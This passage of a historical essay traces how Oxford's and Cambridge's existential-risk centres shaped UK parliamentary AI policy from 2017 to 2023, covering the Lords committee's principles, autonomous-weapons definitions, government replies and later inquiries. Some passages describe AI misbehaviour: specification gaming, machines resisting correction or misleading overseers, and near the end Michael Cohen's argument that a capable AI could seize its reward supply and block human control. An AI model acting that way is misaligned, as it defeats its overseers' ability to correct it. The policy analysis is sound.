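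Similar wording does not prove influence. Brundage and colleagues warned that attackers could corrupt the data from which an AI system learns, and the committee recommended research into protecting datasets from sabotage. But the committee took this concern from two companies, the cybersecurity firm NCC Group and 10x Future Technology. It also noticed that the Cabinet Office's interim cybersecurity strategy discussed the opportunities of AI but not the risks, so it could have made the recommendation without any contribution from FHI or CSER.

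### Five principles for an AI code

The committee wanted companies and public bodies to sign up to a shared code of conduct on AI. In paragraph 417 it suggested five principles as a starting point:

1. AI "should be developed for the common good and benefit of humanity".
2. It "should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness".
3. Nobody should use it to "diminish the data rights or privacy" of people, whether singly or in families and communities.
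4. Every citizen is entitled to an education that makes it possible to "flourish mentally, emotionally and economically" alongside it.
5. Nobody should give it the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

The committee gave no source for any of them. A speaker in the House of Lords' *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (2022) recalled that there had originally been ten.

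The phrase "common good" is the best reason to think that FHI influenced the first. Ridley had read it aloud from FHI's submission at the opening hearing, and Bostrom had then argued for a commitment to the common good in reply to the Bishop of Oxford. So at least two members had discussed the idea with FHI's director, in these words, six months before the committee published them.

Bostrom had been using the phrase for some years. In *Superintelligence* he proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A very similar sentence became the last of the 23 Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and others drew up at a conference in California in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, which had joined FHI and CSER in their 2016 evidence to MPs, organised the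 conference. The Asilomar version adds that the benefit should not go to just one state or organisation, and Bostrom told the Lords the same in nearly the same words.

Bostrom's principle and the Asilomar one say that people should develop superintelligence *only* on certain terms. The Lords committee's principle drops the word "only" and applies to AI, which in the committee's report means narrow AI unless stated otherwise. A company selling software to sort invoices could sign it without changing anything. FHI had also addressed its proposal to the government, whereas the committee's code was for any organisation that developed or used AI. A proposal meant to stop a race between countries or companies had become a general statement of good intentions. The speaker in the 2022 debate treated it as one, and introduced it by agreeing with Lord Holmes that discussions of AI tend to go straight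 to the harms and ignore the good.

Other organisations had said much the same thing. DeepMind told the committee that its new ethics unit would help AI to work "for the benefit of all". The Cabinet Office's 2016 framework for government data scientists began with "public benefit". IBM and the accounting software company Sage had each published principles, the British Standards Institution had a guide to ethical robot design, and Nesta had just drafted ten principles for the use of algorithms in the public sector. The committee mentioned all of these but not FHI or Asilomar. FHI is still the most likely source for the wording, but "common good" is a familiar phrase that a bishop could have suggested independently.

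The fifth principle is the most surprising, because the report had called the real risks "mundane". Its words "hurt" and "destroy" fit the evidence the committee took on weapons, as well as Cotton-Barratt's suggestion to MPs in 2016 that the line might be drawn at letting machines decide to kill. "Deceive" comes from outside that debate and is closer to the evidence on fraudulent emails, or to the committee's description of an imaginary day, in which the reader talks to a bank employee called Sarah and slowly realises that she is software.

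Taken literally, this principle would go further than anything the centres had asked for in 2017. It would bar a country from owning fully autonomous weapons, yet elsewhere in the report the committee declined to take a side on banning them. The principle would not prevent what worried FHI, however, because it covers only power that people have "vested" in a machine. FHI feared machines that would acquire power nobody had given them, by resisting correction or misleading the people in charge.

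It was also unclear who would enforce the code. The committee suggested that a body such as the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation could check whether signatories kept to it and withdraw approval from those that did not. Witnesses disagreed about whether this would work. Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia struggled to explain how the firm ensured that its staff followed its principles. Mike Lynch, a technology entrepreneur, thought voluntary measures were hopeless because nobody agreed on what was acceptable. The investor Eileen Burbidge replied, in effect, that customers would prefer companies that behaved well, an argument much like Bostrom's about attracting researchers. The committee chose a voluntary code that might one day form the basis for a law.

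### Autonomous weapons

According to the House of Lords transcript, Bostrom named autonomous weapons as one possible use of AI within ten years but said nothing more about them. The committee heard detailed evidence on them from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield; Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales; Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House; and Mike Stone, former chief digital officer at the Ministry of Defence.

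The experts spent much of their time on what "autonomous" means. Sharkey described a scale with missiles such as Brimstone at one end, which people aim at a chosen target but which can change course to find it. In the middle is the American Patriot battery, which makes its own decision but gives a human a short time to overrule it. At the other end, a fully autonomous weapon would find and select its own targets. The experts still disagreed about real machines. Wilby thought the Israeli Harpy drone was autonomous because it can circle over an area and decide what to attack. Sharkey thought it was a fairly simple computer system, and complained that arms companies exaggerate their products' autonomy in advertisements and play it down at the United Nations.

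The Ministry of Defence had defined autonomy much more narrowly. Its guidance of September 2017 described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A machine that follows fixed rules is merely "automated", however little a human has to do with it. The ministry also stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The definition limits that promise. If the army bought a weapon that searched an area and fired at anything matching a stored description, with nobody approving the shot, the weapon would be autonomous under the American definition, because it selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It would probably not meet the British definition, so buying it would not break the promise.

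McKendrick gave some support to the narrower usage. She would not call a weapon "genuinely autonomous" if it was told to look for certain features and attacked whatever had them, since it was following a predictable program. The Dutch government's definition does cover such weapons.

Sharkey said that Britain's definition of autonomous weapons was effectively meaningless because it required a machine to be aware and show intention, and he gave the committee eight other definitions. In paragraph 345 of its report, the committee agreed that Britain was "clearly out of step". It thought the definition weakened the country's influence in international talks, where 22 states already supported a ban, and might lead it to use more autonomous weapons without meaning to. It asked the government to convene military and AI experts and, within eight months, adopt a definition the same as, or similar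 to, the rest of the world's.

The demand about how to define autonomous weapons was one of the committee's most specific, but other countries did not share a single definition that Britain could copy. The American and Norwegian definitions cover any weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself, while the Italian one covers only systems that learn, adapt and are "entirely beyond human control". The British minister Matt Hancock had a point when he told the committee that no internationally agreed definition existed. He also thought existing humanitarian law was good enough for future weapons.

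The danger that ever-faster autonomous weapons might cause a conflict to spiral out of control was the one closest to the centres' work, but it hardly came up. Brundage and colleagues mentioned it and called threats of this kind real, important and urgent, but did not cover them because their subject was deliberate misuse. The committee did not discuss it. A better definition of autonomous weapons would help people to talk about runaway escalation but would do nothing to prevent it.

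### The arms race and the global summit

The committee openly took up one of the centres' larger fears. In paragraph 397 it reported a warning from Cambridge that countries might enter an "AI arms race" and disregard safety and ethics in their hurry to build more sophisticated systems. Two paragraphs later it adopted the point itself, writing that Britain should help to steer the world away from such a race. As it had with misuse, the committee credited CFI and not CSER, and its footnote wrongly refers to the note on the DeepMind visit.

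The committee's most ambitious recommendation was that the government hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree a common framework for developing and using AI ethically. The summit would be open to all interested countries, as well as companies, academics and campaigners.

The centres gave a reason for holding a summit, but the committee did not credit anyone with proposing it. The idea could have come from several places. Witnesses had mentioned international conferences on AI in 2016 and 2017, a researcher in space law had called for coordination through the United Nations, and the Chinese government had written that it hoped for closer cooperation with Britain. Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever led in AI would rule the world had also made the AI race a familiar subject. The committee left the Cambridge speakers' pessimism about international restrictions out of the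 chapter in which it proposed the summit.

The committee's second reason was that Britain could not match American and Chinese spending, as witnesses had explained. Nvidia cited a five-billion-dollar investment by the government of one Chinese city, Tianjin, and Microsoft pointed out that China and India had each produced 300,000 computer science graduates in a year when Britain produced 7,000. The committee concluded that vague talk of "leading" in AI was unrealistic, and that Britain should become a pioneer of ethical AI, drawing on its universities, law firms, financial technology companies and diplomats. Bostrom had made a similar point about the moral high ground, as had Hancock and the prime minister, Theresa May.

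Preventing a dangerous race and displaying British leadership are both reasons to hold a summit, but they would lead to different agendas. To prevent a race, the summit would most need the countries likeliest to take part in one, and it should discuss what they might build. If the aim is to display leadership, a statement of principles that everybody is happy to sign can be enough. The committee asked for an ethical framework, which is closer to the second aim. Britain later hosted a world summit on AI, at Bletchley Park in 2023, which was about the risks of the most advanced systems.

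### Regulation and research money

The centres and the committee agreed on regulation, though not because the centres had persuaded the committee. The committee wrote in its summary that AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage". Paragraph 386 is slightly narrower, rejecting only "blanket" AI-specific regulation and leaving AI to each sector's existing regulator.

Most of the witnesses the committee quoted opposed new laws or wanted to wait. The trade body techUK, which represents more than 950 companies, thought data protection law already covered the main concerns. The Law Society thought AI was too new for anyone to see where the gaps in the law were. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, said firms would respond to new laws by no longer calling their software AI. But two legal academics at Newcastle wanted urgent action, and the law firm Bristows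 argued that strict rules can build trust, as they have in aviation. The committee observed that few witnesses had said clearly what regulation they wanted, which must have made it easier to recommend no new regulation.

The committee also quoted Michael Wooldridge, who had told the first hearing that AI-specific legislation was "not the right way to go". It did not mention that Bostrom had immediately agreed with him. Nor did it cite the submission from Beard and colleagues, who had warned that government intervention could increase the risks as well as reduce them.

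The witnesses in this part of the report also had different reasons, mostly a fear that bad rules would slow innovation. Joseph Reger, the chief technology officer of Fujitsu in Europe and neighbouring regions, argued that AI needed no regulation because it was "a competitive race", and the faster Britain ran the better. CSER's researchers saw that kind of race as the danger. The committee printed Reger's argument twenty-one paragraphs before the Cambridge warning and did not comment on the contradiction.

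The words "at this stage" left room for later regulation. The committee wanted the new Government Office for AI to look for gaps in existing rules. It also thought the plans for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation could serve as a blueprint for a regulator if the country ever needed one. The idea resembles the Warnock-style commission that FHI and CSER had asked MPs for in 2016, but it reached the Lords from other sources. Hancock told the committee that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the regulator that grew out of Mary Warnock's inquiry, showed how such an approach could work. Baroness Harding had praised the Warnock inquiry in written evidence. But Hancock insisted that the new centre would not be a regulator, and the committee warned against turning it into one by accident.

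The committee rejected a proposal for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and asked the government to report to Parliament every year on its AI policies. Huw Price had wanted someone to monitor the technology itself. Parliament could learn from an annual policy report whether ministers had set up the right offices and spent money well, but not necessarily whether AI had become more dangerous.

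On research funding, the committee wanted the state and private companies to share the cost of more PhD places. It also wanted secure funding for the Alan Turing Institute and investment in kinds of AI other than deep learning. FHI could have welcomed all of this, and Oxford credits the centre with some influence over the PhD places. But the committee's reasons were skills and innovation. Cotton-Barratt had told MPs that government could usefully pay for research on keeping very capable systems under control. The committee proposed no money for this in its summary or its chapters on risk and policy.

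### What got through

| Proposal | Closest text or statement from a centre | Paragraphs | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant applicants must consider misuse | FHI on fraudulent emails; Cambridge researchers on withholding some research | 321–329 | Strong for the problem, which the committee cited; no source for the remedy |
| AI for the common good | FHI's submission, which Ridley quoted at a hearing | 417 | Probable; same phrase, but no citation |
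| No autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive | Cotton-Barratt to MPs in 2016, on machines that decide to kill | 417 | Weak |
| New definition of autonomous weapons | A passing mention by Bostrom | 334–346 | None visible; Sharkey is the main source |
| Global summit | Cambridge warning of an arms race | 397–403 | Strong for one of the reasons; none visible for the summit |
| No blanket AI-specific regulation | Bostrom's agreement with Wooldridge; Beard on the harm intervention can do | 372–386 | Weak; the committee relied on others |
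| Preparing for catastrophic risk or loss of control | FHI's and CSER's written evidence | None | No recommendation |

The centres' concerns about existing technology generally had more influence on the recommendations. Concerns about fraudulent emails and misused research led to a recommendation, but concerns about catastrophic risk from future systems did not. The committee's exclusion of AGI explains only part of this difference, since narrow systems can cause catastrophes too.

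The committee usually heard about a present danger from more than one witness. NCC Group told it that criminals would start using AI as soon as doing so was profitable, and in a poll at a 2017 cybersecurity conference, 62% of attendees believed that hackers were already using it. This was better evidence than anyone could offer about superintelligence, and the committee was right to give it weight.

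Present dangers also tended to be an existing body's responsibility. Research councils already read grant applications, and the Ministry of Defence already had a definition it could change. No part of government was responsible for loss of control, so a recommendation about it would probably have meant creating a new body or expanding the remit of one that did not exist yet. One witness, Nicola Perrin, had asked the committee not to suggest "yet another new body". Ministers then announced several, and the committee wrote that it had kept her request in mind.

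The centres were partly responsible for this. The FHI and CSER publication that attracted most notice during the inquiry looked only five years ahead. In it, Brundage and colleagues mentioned the forecasts from the 2017 survey of AI researchers but set the implications aside as largely outside their scope. They also excluded a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups. These limits were reasonable for a study of misuse, but they meant that a peer who followed the footnote would find the centres writing mainly about hackers, drones and propaganda.

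The arms race was the one concern about more advanced AI that the committee accepted. Members could take it seriously without believing in superintelligence, because they could see America and China spending money on AI and read what Putin had said. It also gave Britain a flattering role. But the committee never explained what might go wrong if the winner of the race had neglected safety. The centres feared that the result could be a machine that nobody could correct or switch off. Without that explanation, a minister could read the passage on the arms race as a warning about trade and diplomacy.

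## The government's reply and Parliament's return to extreme risk, 2018–2022

The government replied to the Lords in June 2018. Ministers printed each of the committee's 74 recommendations with an answer underneath, so a subject the committee had left out of its recommendations was likely to be missing from the reply too. Its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) contains nothing about AGI, superintelligence, or existential or catastrophic risk. Ministers did call AI an "exponential group of technologies", but they were explaining how it would raise productivity.

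### What ministers accepted and refused

The table lists their answers to the recommendations closest to the centres' concerns.

| Recommendation | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make grant applicants consider misuse | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes public research money, agreed but thought its existing checks would do | Accepted, with no new requirement |
| Cover the risks of AI in the cybersecurity strategy | The department responsible would consider it | Welcomed |
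| Draw up an AI code | The new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would choose its projects after a consultation | Deferred |
| Adopt a new definition of autonomous weapons within eight months | The Ministry of Defence had "no plans to change the definition" | Refused |
| Hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 | A list of new public bodies and spending | Not answered |
| Avoid blanket AI-specific regulation | The government agreed | Accepted |
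| Report to Parliament every year on AI policy | Existing reporting arrangements would continue and might change later | Deferred |

On misuse, UKRI replied that its reviewers already assessed ethical issues and would take concerns about AI into account. The Cambridge researchers had wanted scientists to ask who else might use their results. UKRI's reply did not guarantee this, because a reviewer can check a project for ethical problems without raising that question with the applicant.

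The Ministry of Defence justified its refusal by pointing out that a United Nations group of experts had not yet agreed on a definition. But the committee had argued that Britain's unusual definition made such agreement harder to reach.

Ministers gave the same two-paragraph answer on the AI code in two parts of the document. They did not say whether they agreed with the committee's five principles, including the one about the common good. In their answer on the summit, they described the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the AI Council and a package of up to £950 million for the industry, but did not say whether the summit would take place.

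Ministers came closest to looking ahead in their plans for regulation, which included a ministerial working group to "scan the horizon" for areas where rules needed to adapt to new technologies, and a £10 million fund to help regulators experiment. CSER had asked the committee to consider how government action might reduce or increase catastrophic risk, and the working group could have taken up that question. But ministers wanted the group to support emerging technologies by finding outdated rules, not to look for dangers.

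The government also resisted one of the committee's firmer conclusions, that nobody should use an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can explain its decisions. The health department objected that many of the most important medical uses would depend on deep learning, whose workings are hard to explain, and that patients could lose the benefit under such a rule. This objection is reasonable for a program that reads scans under a doctor's supervision, but less reassuring as a general attitude to systems that nobody understands.

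### Rees's speech in November 2018

The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018. Lord Clement-Jones told the House that his committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", but was not blindly optimistic either. The evidence had persuaded members that people could avoid or reduce the risks. He gave the government's reply a "mixed scorecard" and called its answer on weapons deeply worrying (House of Lords, 2018).

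Martin Rees was the peer best placed to object to the committee's omissions. He had co-founded CSER, and four months earlier he had chaired the meeting in Parliament at which Bostrom set out the control problem. But he called the report "timely and balanced" in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* and did not mention its dismissal of superintelligence.

He began by calling machine learning a potentially stupendous breakthrough. He said it could manage traffic and electricity grids, or search vast numbers of possibilities for better drugs and materials. It might even let China run the efficient planned economy that Marx could only have dreamed of. He said AI was still at the "baby stage" and that it would be rash to predict the next 20 years, since few people 20 years earlier had foreseen what smartphones would do.

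He then said that people should have a right to an explanation when an algorithm sends them to prison, recommends them for surgery or gives them a poor credit rating, and should be able to contest the reasons. He thought people would be entitled to feel uneasy about leaving such decisions entirely to a machine, even with good evidence that it did better than humans on average. He also worried about convincing fake videos, strangers using facial recognition on a train, and the shift of power from governments to the companies that hold people's data.

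Rees told the House about the report on malicious use that his "colleagues at Cambridge and Oxford" had helped to write, and summarised its warnings about cyberattacks, drones and targeted misinformation. He said that the report focused on the near term, and he did not describe his colleagues' work on the longer term.

The longest part of Rees's speech was about jobs. He expected machines to take over much of manufacturing and retail, along with routine legal work, accountancy, computer coding and some surgery. He thought plumbing and gardening would be among the hardest jobs to automate. He expected the resulting wealth to go to a small elite unless governments redistributed it, and he would rather spend it on employing many more carers, with better pay and status, than on giving everybody an income. He described a disabled person living alone who has to claim benefits online and has nobody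 to help when something goes wrong. His only question to the minister was whether the "earnings of robots" could pay for care at Scandinavian levels.

Near the end, Rees turned to machines that might surpass people. Computers learn by repeating a task a huge number of times and getting an immediate reward for success. A program can play millions of games of Go, but to learn how people behave it would have to watch them in real homes and workplaces, and Rees said it would find real life bewilderingly slow. People would regard AIs as truly intelligent only once this barrier was overcome, and "perhaps it never will be". If it was, the machines' much faster thoughts and reactions "could then give them advantages over us".

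That half-sentence was all he said about the possibility that had helped prompt CSER's founding, and he did not say what the advantages might lead to. He then reported two views without choosing between them: DeepMind's staff had become more confident about the pace of progress after a new version of AlphaGo reached its goal years early, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought such projections would remain science fiction for a long time.

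The barrier was lower than Rees expected. Language models learned much about human behaviour from text people had already written, without having to watch anyone in real time. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early model of this kind, appeared less than two years after the debate. But most specialists were surprised by how well learning from text worked, and Rees himself had said that prediction would be rash.

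Rees's restraint is harder to explain than Bostrom's at the hearing the year before, because nobody had given Rees a ten-year limit. He may have thought a short speech in a courteous debate was a poor place for an unfamiliar argument. Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe, who had read an outline of Rees's work on the prospects for humanity, remarked that Rees "did not say a great deal on that today".

### The other peers and the minister

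According to the House of Lords transcript, the Bishop of Oxford said that when the inquiry began he had lain awake thinking about conscious machines, killer robots and AGI. He now thought those risks were probably "more than a generation away", and during the inquiry he had lain awake over AI's present effect on politics, work and public trust instead. In support, he quoted CFI's Stephen Cave, who had said at the report's launch that democracy, equality and social cohesion were too important to break.

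A generation is about 25 or 30 years, so the bishop's guess was close to the results of some surveys the centres relied on. He and the centres disagreed mainly about whether a danger that far away needed attention yet.

Lord Giddens went further than he had at the hearing, saying there were "good logical reasons" why machines would never match or surpass human intelligence. He did not explain them. He was still worried about weapons that might escape direct human control.

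John Reid, a former defence secretary, came closest to describing the control problem. He warned of "specification gaming", in which a machine achieves the goal it was given by a method its makers never intended. He thought that writing something like "the public good" into a machine's goals was far harder than making it intelligent. FHI's researchers would have agreed with nearly all of this, but Reid used it to argue about legal responsibility. Since nobody can meaningfully punish a machine, he wanted a human to answer for each system, with records showing who had written and tested the software. This would give companies a strong reason to be careful, but it works only while the responsible person can still correct the machine.

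The Earl of Erroll gave a comic example of the same problem, in which someone asks a computer to fix the health service's finances. The computer finds research suggesting that smokers die younger and pay far more in tax than their final illnesses cost, so it recommends that more people smoke. It has answered the question as asked, and the fault lies in what the question left out.

Des Browne, another former defence secretary, brought up CSER. He declared that he was a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that was starting to work with CSER, and had met CSER researchers the previous week. Browne quoted Shahar Avin at some length on why Britain should lead the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which Avin and two colleagues were about to attend. He also warned that such weapons could increase the risk of "uncontrolled escalation" in a crisis between major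 powers. He wanted the House to begin a full inquiry into the weapons at once.

Viscount Hanworth thought the main hazards of AI were "familiar and mundane", almost the committee's own phrase. He was thinking of school league tables and failed government computer projects.

Lord Henley, the business minister who replied for the government, took up Rees's remark about prediction and said that Britain needed to be ready for "a whole range of possibilities" over the next 20 or 30 years. He was explaining why the government had an industrial strategy, and his examples were skills, visas and research spending, though the remark taken by itself is very close to the centres' case for early preparation. He compared hasty regulation to the law that once required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor car. He said the government would continue to "engage" on autonomous weapons but would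 not go much further. He did not answer Rees's question about carers, and no one had asked him about loss of control.

### The follow-up of 2020

The AI committee had disbanded, but in 2020 the House's Liaison Committee tested a new procedure for following up the work of such committees, starting with this one. Several of the original members took part, and the Liaison Committee published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* that December.

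The follow-up, as Clement-Jones summarised it in a later debate (House of Lords, 2022), called for faster progress on public trust in data, on turning ethical principles into working standards, on digital skills and on attracting researchers from abroad. It also asked for a Cabinet committee to commission and approve a five-year national strategy for AI. Ministers replied in February 2021 that they would write a strategy but would not set up the committee.

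The follow-up returned to autonomous weapons. The prime minister had just announced a centre to speed up the military use of AI, and the peers thought Britain's definition of such weapons would hinder its work with allies. The government was more forthcoming this time. It compared the definitions at length and reported that NATO had agreed on the meanings of "autonomous" and "automated", although there was still no comprehensive definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

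Clement-Jones did not mention AGI or catastrophic risk in his summary. This was probably to be expected, because the procedure was designed to check progress on earlier recommendations, and none of those had dealt with either subject. The new procedure made it harder for ministers to ignore the committee's 2018 recommendations, but it gave the centres no new way to raise subjects the committee had left out.

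### An inquiry that began with extreme risk

By then the Lords had already started an inquiry that did give them one. On 15 October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the House appointed a committee to "consider risk assessment and risk planning in the context of disruptive national hazards" (House of Lords, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, 2021). Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative, chaired it, and its members included Rees, Browne and Clement-Jones.

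The pandemic had made unlikely disasters much easier to talk about. Arbuthnot later recalled in a Lords debate that officials had thought a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people (House of Lords, 2023). *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a briefing from this period by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that pandemics and emerging technologies posed a threat similar to climate change and perhaps graver. It discussed AI alongside bioweapons and laboratory leaks.

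CSER's written evidence, by Avin and colleagues, starts with definitions. "Extreme risk" covers both global and existential catastrophes. A global catastrophe is usually one that kills at least 10% of humanity, though some researchers use a threshold of ten million deaths. An existential catastrophe is one that allows no meaningful recovery, a definition close to Bostrom's earlier one.

They then proposed splitting any extreme risk into three parts:

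1. a critical system that people depend on, and that a threat pushes beyond its safe limits;
2. a way for the damage to spread around the world;
3. a reason why people fail to prevent or contain it.

In a pandemic, the critical system is the human body, the disease spreads through transport and personal contact, and slow detection hinders efforts to stop it. The evidence also applies this scheme to climate change, but not to AI. An AI example might start with electricity companies in many countries handing control of their grids to the same software. The grid is the critical system, the shared software spreads the fault, and the operators fail to stop it because they no longer understand the software or cannot risk turning it off. Such a disaster does not require superintelligence, so the scheme avoids the argument about AGI that the centres had lost in 2018. But it barely addresses the risk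 of a machine that actively resists correction.

Avin and colleagues named AI as one of the technologies that could drive extreme risk. They proposed that Britain take an early lead on arms control for military AI, above all where it might affect nuclear weapons. They also wanted the government to fund regulation, auditing and academic research, so that people outside the companies could hold developers to account, and to help set international norms while the rules for AI were still unsettled. These proposals were more concrete than what CSER had outlined in 2017, and a department could have started on any of them. None depended on a date for AGI, and the evidence did not give one.

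### Beard and Cave before the committee

On 13 January 2021 Simon Beard and Cave, neither of whom had testified at the AI committee's hearings, appeared before the risk committee at a session on technology. The other witnesses were Caroline Gorski, who ran a data laboratory at Rolls-Royce, and John Thornhill, innovation editor of the *Financial Times*. Thornhill began his first answer by recommending Rees's book *On the Future* as the place to start any discussion of technological worries (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). Beard introduced himself as "a bit like a doom-monger", but pointed out that the committee had invited an expert on existential risk.

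He then said that modern farming depends on so many technologies that a failure in any of them could be dangerous, and that most electricity generation was still making climate change worse. He asked members not to focus only on one frightening thing.

In the hearing's main argument about AI, Cave said that AI, like the steam engine, was a general technology and so did not belong on a list of separate dangers next to flooding. He asked the peers to imagine a committee studying the risks of the steam engine 200 years earlier. It might have written rules to stop boilers exploding and workers catching their hands in the gears, but it would have missed industrial warfare, rapid urbanisation and the rise of communism and fascism. He said the government should start from outcomes it wanted to avoid, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask how AI might make each one more likely.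 He worried in particular that automation would make health care and the energy grid more complex and harder to oversee.

This is a good way to find dangers that cross departmental boundaries. Its weakness for the centres' purposes is that officials could consider power cuts, riots and election interference one by one and never ask whether people might lose control of AI altogether. Somebody would have to add loss of control to the list of outcomes, which Cave did not suggest.

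Beard criticised the government's main tool for ranking dangers, the National Security Risk Assessment, for looking only at the immediate future, treating risks as separate events, and giving more attention to attacks than to accidents or weaknesses in whole systems. It was also secret, so outside researchers could not check it properly. A danger expected in 2040 or 2060 would hardly register in such an assessment, however serious. He gave a similar example from the Ministry of Defence, which assessed new technology when buying it but did not consider how it would interact with other technology 10, 20 or 30 years later.

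He said the best-trained forecasters could make very good predictions about the next 12 months, but there was no real evidence that anyone did better than anyone else beyond that. This strengthened his case for bringing together people with different knowledge instead of relying on a few experts. It also weakened the evidence FHI had drawn from surveys of AI researchers, which asked for predictions decades ahead.

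Rees had a chance to ask Beard, a CSER colleague, about the long-term danger in public. He asked, "looking somewhat ahead in AI", whether cyberattackers and defenders would enter an arms race. Beard replied that they had been in one for 30 or 40 years, and that AI was increasingly able to exploit the weakest point in any system, its human users. He added that teaching the public about AI was like teaching quantum mechanics in 1930, when scientists did not yet understand it.

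Only Thornhill mentioned existential risk from AI. He told members that experts disagreed widely about it, with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes the danger seriously, at one end and Rodney Brooks at the other. He was making a point about how journalists should report the subject, and no one followed it up.

Gorski's concern was unexpectedly close to FHI's. She said an AI could be trustworthy, in the sense that it always behaved as its makers expected, and still be "reliably nefarious". Rolls-Royce therefore looked at fairness and safety as well as reliability. It also monitored its programs for "drift", which occurs when a system that keeps learning starts to behave in unexpected ways. She thought the public discussion of AI safety was still immature. Her examples were inspection robots and engine monitoring, and her company worked under strict aviation rules that did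 not apply to most AI developers.

### What the committee concluded, and what had changed

The committee published its report on 3 December 2021. According to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*, the report's central conclusion was that government should stop trying to forecast and reduce separate risks and instead prepare the whole of society to cope with whatever happened. This meant treating AI as one more source of disruption that a resilient country should be able to withstand.

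Resilience suits many of the dangers that Beard and Cave described. A hospital that can work without its computers is safer whether a hacker, a software fault or a flood disables them. Resilience suits existential risk much less well, because by CSER's definition nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe. People have to prevent it, which requires studying that particular danger. CSER had asked for policies on specific risks as well as general resilience. Rees was still unsatisfied a year later, and told the House that the country was "in denial" about new threats (Rees (2023), in *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*).

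The centres got a different hearing than in 2017, largely because of what they were asked. In 2017 they had to fit catastrophe under other headings. The risk committee asked respondents what they understood by "extreme risk" and how the government could consider the widest possible range of dangers, so CSER could open with human extinction without first showing that it was relevant.

The membership also helped. None of the AI committee's thirteen members had come from one of the centres, whereas Rees had co-founded CSER and Browne was by then a visiting researcher there. The friendlier reception is therefore weaker evidence that the centres had won over Parliament, since they were partly talking to their own colleagues.

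Michael Wooldridge had argued in 2017 that general AI was not in sight. No witness at the technology hearing repeated that argument or made the case for worrying about general AI. Beard and Cave advised members on how a government should think about risk, and their advice would have been much the same if general AI were impossible. The centres had gained authority as experts on catastrophe in general, but the possibility of losing control of AI received hardly more attention than before. The pandemic may also explain some of that authority, since it would have made almost any committee more willing to listen.

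### The National AI Strategy and the debate of 2022

The clearest official statement on the subject in these years came in the government's National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan published in September 2021. In one sentence, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI and the unforeseeable changes it would bring to Britain and the world.

Three years after its reply left out AGI, the government had described the danger in the terms used by researchers who studied it. The risk committee's report cannot have prompted this, because it came out more than two months later, although officials may have followed the committee's hearings. The sentence did not itself commit the government to spend money on the problem or make anyone responsible for it.

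Peers said little about AGI when they debated the 2020 follow-up report on 25 May 2022, almost a year and a half after its publication. According to the House of Lords transcript, Clement-Jones called the strategy's objectives "absolutely spot on" without referring to AGI. He did mention Gato, a new DeepMind program that could perform 604 different tasks, and Lord McNally joked that doing 604 things at once described Clement-Jones perfectly. Four years earlier, Clement-Jones's committee had reported little to no progress towards general AI. A single program with so many uses was at least a reason to revisit that finding, but nobody did.

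Rees did not speak. The bishop said that even the best AI came nowhere near the complexity of the human mind. Lord Evans, a former head of MI5, complained that the media swung between excessive enthusiasm and "tales of the apocalypse", and asked for a balanced debate.

Browne was the only peer to raise AGI, in a speech about weapons. He feared that once AI developed into AGI, weapons systems could advance too fast for people to physically keep up. He quoted General Sir Richard Barrons, a former head of Joint Forces Command, who thought AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

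Browne also drew a lesson from the Post Office scandal. From 1999, English courts had presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. This had made it easier to convict hundreds of sub-postmasters on evidence from faulty accounting software. He said the law should presume the opposite about lethal machines, or insist on meaningful human control. The Post Office software was an ordinary program, so his example shows that people can give a machine too much authority even when it is not intelligent.

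Lord Parkinson, replying for the government, said the strategy's three aims were to invest in AI for the long term, spread its benefits across the economy, and govern it in a way that encouraged innovation and protected the public. He promised a defence AI strategy that summer, with an updated position on autonomous weapons, and a white paper on regulation later in the year. He did not mention the government's own sentence from eight months earlier, which he could have quoted to answer Browne's point about AGI.

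## British policy on advanced AI since 2023

In November 2022, six months after peers debated the follow-up report, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that could write fluently on almost any subject. Most politicians had only heard about general-purpose AI from specialists until ChatGPT let them try it for themselves.

### Two Oxford researchers before MPs

On 25 January 2023, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee heard evidence for its inquiry into the governance of AI from Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, and Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning there. Cohen told the MPs that superhuman AI posed a different kind of risk from other AI because "it could kill everyone".

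He explained the danger by comparing AI to a dog. People train a dog by giving it treats when it behaves well, but a dog that finds the treat cupboard can help itself and no longer has a reason to obey. Many AI systems also learn from a reward, which is a number that goes up when they do what their trainers want. A very capable system might discover that it could get more reward by taking control of whatever supplies the number than by doing its task. It would then have a reason to stop people from taking back control, and to gather resources so that they never could.

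Cohen and Osborne had published a formal version of this argument with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2022. It depends on the assumptions that the machine can plan well in unfamiliar situations, can defeat the people trying to stop it, and prioritises the reward over the task. The last is perhaps the most doubtful, because nobody can reliably tell what a trained system has come to pursue.

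Osborne thought the bleak scenario was realistic. He described an arms race in which countries and companies seemed willing to abandon caution, though he took some hope from the world's record of controlling nuclear weapons.

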